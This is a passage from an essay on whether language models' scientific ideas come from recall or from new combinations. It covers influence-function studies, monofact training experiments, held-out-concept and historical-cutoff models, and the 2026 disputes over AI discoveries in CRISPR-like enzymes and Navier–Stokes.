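Si's software retrieves related papers and gives them to the model before it proposes anything. A borrowed method could therefore have come from the context or from the weights, which makes the mechanism harder to identify. Some combinational creativity would also score a 4. Swanson, too, built his hypothesis from other people's findings, though he credited them. The scale doesn't measure whether a combination yields something that none of its sources contained.

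In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by Si's group, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a person or a model. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. Scores for the models' ideas fell further than those for the human ideas, including on novelty, and the models' lead disappeared. A novelty rating seems to depend a lot on how much detail the reviewer has seen. It is evidence about what surprised a few experts, but only weak evidence about what the training corpus contained.

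### Estimating which documents mattered

Neither a text search nor an expert can establish that a model used the document its answer resembles. The direct way to find out would be to delete the document, train the model again and compare the answers, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of document x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

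Here θ is the model's weights, f is the quantity of interest (such as the log probability of an answer), and L(x, θ) is the model's error on document x. ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far the weights would shift if the document counted for slightly more. A document gets a high score if learning a little more from it would make the answer more probable.

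A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. If it learns to predict the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6, then θ = 3. With L = (θ − x)²/2, H equals 1, and the influence of the 6 on the prediction is 6 − 3 = 3. Deleting the 6 removes a quarter of the data, so the estimated change is −3/4, giving a prediction of 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, so the estimated change has the right direction and roughly the right size.

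Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. Some of those documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so an English text search would have missed them.

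For the mathematical questions, by contrast, the answer appeared among the top 500 documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, though some of the answers occurred elsewhere in the 5 million. Many of the influential documents instead demonstrated the method. For questions about the slope of a line, they included computer code and textbook exercises that calculate a slope from two points. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too.

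A model's answer can therefore draw on a procedure it learned from many documents about other subjects. Neither account fits this well, since the model neither blended two topics nor joined two facts through a bridge entity. A list of papers on the subject of a new idea may also leave out much of what the model drew on, such as documents from which it learned how to look for a counterexample.

The study covered 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant and because similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly did not produce the same pattern. They also ignored fine-tuning and calculated influence only through some of each network's layers.

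This method can be applied unchanged to a link between distant concepts. Suppose a model answers "fish oil" to a question about Raynaud's. If it matched concepts across the corpus, papers on fish oil and blood viscosity should rank high even though they never mention Raynaud's. If the top documents mention both fish oil and Raynaud's, the model probably recalled the link.

### Facts that appear only once

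Retraining a model on altered data gives stronger evidence than an estimate, and it is affordable if researchers alter only the last stage of training. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* to find out what kind of data helps a model reach facts that the data leave out.

Uzunoglu and colleagues begin with the Good–Turing estimate, a rule from the 1950s. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Likewise, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data (a monofact) estimates how much of the truth the training data have missed. Kalai and Vempala had earlier used this share to set a minimum on how often a well-calibrated model states falsehoods.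 Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries, too, have to come from what the training data missed.

They divide unseen statements into plausible candidates and a much larger mass of arbitrary ones. If each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, the ratio of true to false statements that the model can expect to produce among the candidates lies between

α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

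If each candidate has a one in four chance of being true, for example, the model should produce on average three false statements for each discovery. Choosing safer candidates improves the ratio, but the results are closer to what people already knew.

In the main experiment, two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, had to name a material given its chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that hid its composition. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cut-offs. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose set of elements appeared only once, from none to all. The models named more of the later materials correctly as this share rose. The same happened when the task was to find a single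 edit to a stretch of DNA that would produce a specified activity.

Variety alone doesn't explain the effect. In another test, every training set had 10,000 examples drawn from 5,000 sets of elements, but the number of discoveries still rose with the share that appeared only once. Repeating the same training data three or five times removed the effect. When the test materials came from the same copy of the database as the training data, false formulas increased along with discoveries, as the theory predicts.

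However, the experiment matches the theory only loosely, because it counts sets of elements rather than facts. A formula missing from a database can also have already appeared in a journal. The bigger limitation is that the prompt named the elements, so the model was filling a gap in a mostly specified space. Training on DNA examples that appeared only once helped slightly with materials, but only when the model had also trained on materials. This is some evidence that training on a distant field can help, but it doesn't show that the model connected any particular concepts.

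### A model that has never seen zero

A sharper experiment is to leave one concept out of training and see whether the model can still arrive at it. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this in *Nothing from Something* with a real concept, the number zero, whereas Balesni and colleagues controlled their training facts by inventing them.

Researchers trained small networks on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. The networks then had to solve problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. Some networks had first learned English from web text stripped of digits and mathematical symbols, because the researchers suspected that knowing words like "nothing" might help.

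None of the networks succeeded, however long they were trained. The GPT-2-sized network that had already been trained on English solved more than 60 per cent of the problems after 64 examples with zero, and more than 90 per cent after 1,024. Training on English cut the number of examples needed by about half.

Zeng and colleagues then left out each of the other digits in turn. Digits in the middle, such as 4 and 5, were the easiest to do without, while 0 and 9 were the hardest. The middle digits also had more neighbors with similar embeddings. Zeng and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network interpolates between neighboring digits and can't extrapolate past the ends.

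This resembles what Bonnasse-Gahot found with images, where closeness to the training examples predicted success. But the result again depends on the space used to measure closeness. The training answers included both negative and positive numbers, so zero, as a number, falls within their range. It is at the edge only if the network treats digits as an ordered row of symbols from 0 to 9.

The failure is also weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because someone who had seen 0 only as the second half of 10 might reasonably not know what 2 + 6 + 0 means. The networks answered without written reasoning, and the largest that Zeng and colleagues tried had about a billion parameters. The design is still good, because the researchers controlled every source of information about zero and could measure how much the networks needed.

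### Models that stop at a date

A training cut-off date withholds everything that people discovered after it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on Nature's reporting, describes what happened when people tried similar things.

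Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the elevator thought experiment that later led Einstein toward general relativity. In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books.

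It is hard to tell how much the nearly correct answer means without knowing how many answers Hla collected. A model trained on old physics could also have picked up a similar idea from its training text, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles.

Keeping later knowledge out was difficult. Levine's group found that talkie, their model of the world before 1931, could correctly answer some questions about the 1950s. Libraries misdate books, and digitized collections include later material. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 model includes some post-1900 data, which this stricter version leaves out. Training such a model to converse can also bring in modern knowledge. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, notes that the model's developer used conversations written by Claude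 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which weakens the claim that it learned nothing from after 1899.

One check is to compare how well a model predicts text from before and after its cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports this in bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction. The basic version of talkie scored 1.14 on earlier text and 1.61 on later text, a ratio of 1.41. Llama 3.1 8B, with a cut-off in 2023, had almost the same ratio, at 0.86 and 1.21. An increase of that size suggests that talkie's training data mostly stops at its cut-off, but an average over many texts could not reveal whether the data includes a few stray pages about quantum mechanics, which might be enough for the model to learn the idea.

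Historical models are also weak. Talkie had 260 billion training tokens, less than 2 per cent of what Llama 3.1 8B received. If it can't find a later discovery, it may lack ordinary reasoning ability rather than the ability to invent.

The person running the test can leak the answer as well. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins describes BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Its makers gave it data that already fitted the laws, so they had already decided which observations mattered. Anyone who chooses to tell a model about elevators and the photoelectric effect has also made some of that decision, which makes the test closer to closed discovery than to open discovery.

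Some researchers expect language models to fail the Einstein test however well people run it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that the models can find patterns in data and derive theorems from axioms, but cannot propose the axioms when data are scarce, as they were in 1915. 张 also describes an experiment that supports this view. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model learned something about the orbits, but came up with a different, wrong law for each system. One would expect this from a model that fits each region of its data separately.

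In *All the math we will not see*, the mathematician Della Corte (2026) makes a broader argument by imagining two language models, one in Babylon in 600 BC that has read only Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics, and one in London in 1550. Della Corte doubts that anyone would expect the first to produce Archimedes' results on floating bodies, or the second to invent set-theoretic forcing, a technique from the 1960s. Yet many people are confident that a model trained on today's mathematics could take over the work of future mathematicians. Della Corte attributes this difference to hindsight, because we know how much mathematics was still undiscovered in those earlier periods but can't see how much is undiscovered now.

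His reason is that mathematics grows out of practical needs, physical experience and taste as well as earlier mathematics. Mapmaking contributed to geometry, for example, and gambling to probability. A language model gets very little of these outside influences directly.

There is a double standard, but the comparison is too demanding. No Babylonian could have gone straight to Archimedes' results either, and London's mathematicians needed four centuries and many intermediate steps to reach forcing. A fairer question is whether the 1550 model could reach what people found by 1560. Della Corte also allows for AI results of the highest technical difficulty, so the proofs of October and November don't refute him. He doubts that such results add up to the mathematics people would otherwise have made.

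General relativity is a poor test of whether models join distant concepts, because it required much more than joining two published findings. A better test would be a modest link between two findings that were both published before the training cut-off and first connected soon after it. For Swanson's link, the corpus would have to end in 1985. Such a corpus is harder to assemble than one ending in 1930, partly because most of the later literature is still under copyright.

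### Two disputes over unpublished work

Outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models. In 2026, two groups of researchers suspected that an AI's discovery drew on their unpublished work.

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific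 discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

Both could be right. Two groups that search DNA databases for unusual enzymes may well find the same one, so the overlap could have occurred without a leak. Mestre also suspects that people told the agents where to look. This matters just as much for how models get ideas, because if they did, part of the discovery came from the context. Publishing the agents' instructions and search logs would help settle whether they did, without access to the training data.

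The other dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had constructed a flow that breaks down in finite time under a smooth outside force. The work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to The Week's *Proof* (2026). A few hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published a statement about closely related results he had obtained with Levent Alpöge, including a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They also believed they had a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but had not finished checking it. They had worked on the problem for months and say that OpenAI's proof took from their unpublished work. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid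 swirl of controversy*.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI models heavily, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to an anonymous Belgian researcher in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). This made private data a concern, because OpenAI's model could have started from a nearly finished strategy if drafts that passed through Codex had reached the company's training data or the agents' context. In a New York Times column summarized by The Week, Zeynep Tufekci asks whether OpenAI would even be able to tell if this had happened.

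The best argument for OpenAI is that the basic approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Buckmaster acknowledged, and that they had developed it over several years. A model that knew their research could have extended it the same way Buckmaster and Alpöge did without seeing the pair's drafts. A shared strategy is therefore weak evidence of copying, and a shared oddity, like the design mistake Howard spotted in Claude's compiler, would be much stronger. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's training data and usage logs could look for the drafts, though a search for matching words would miss a paraphrase.

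If the drafts reached the model, its proof is partly recall, which is neither blending nor joining. If they didn't, the proof may still extend a single existing line of research, which would make it an impressive result but a poor example of connecting distant ideas.
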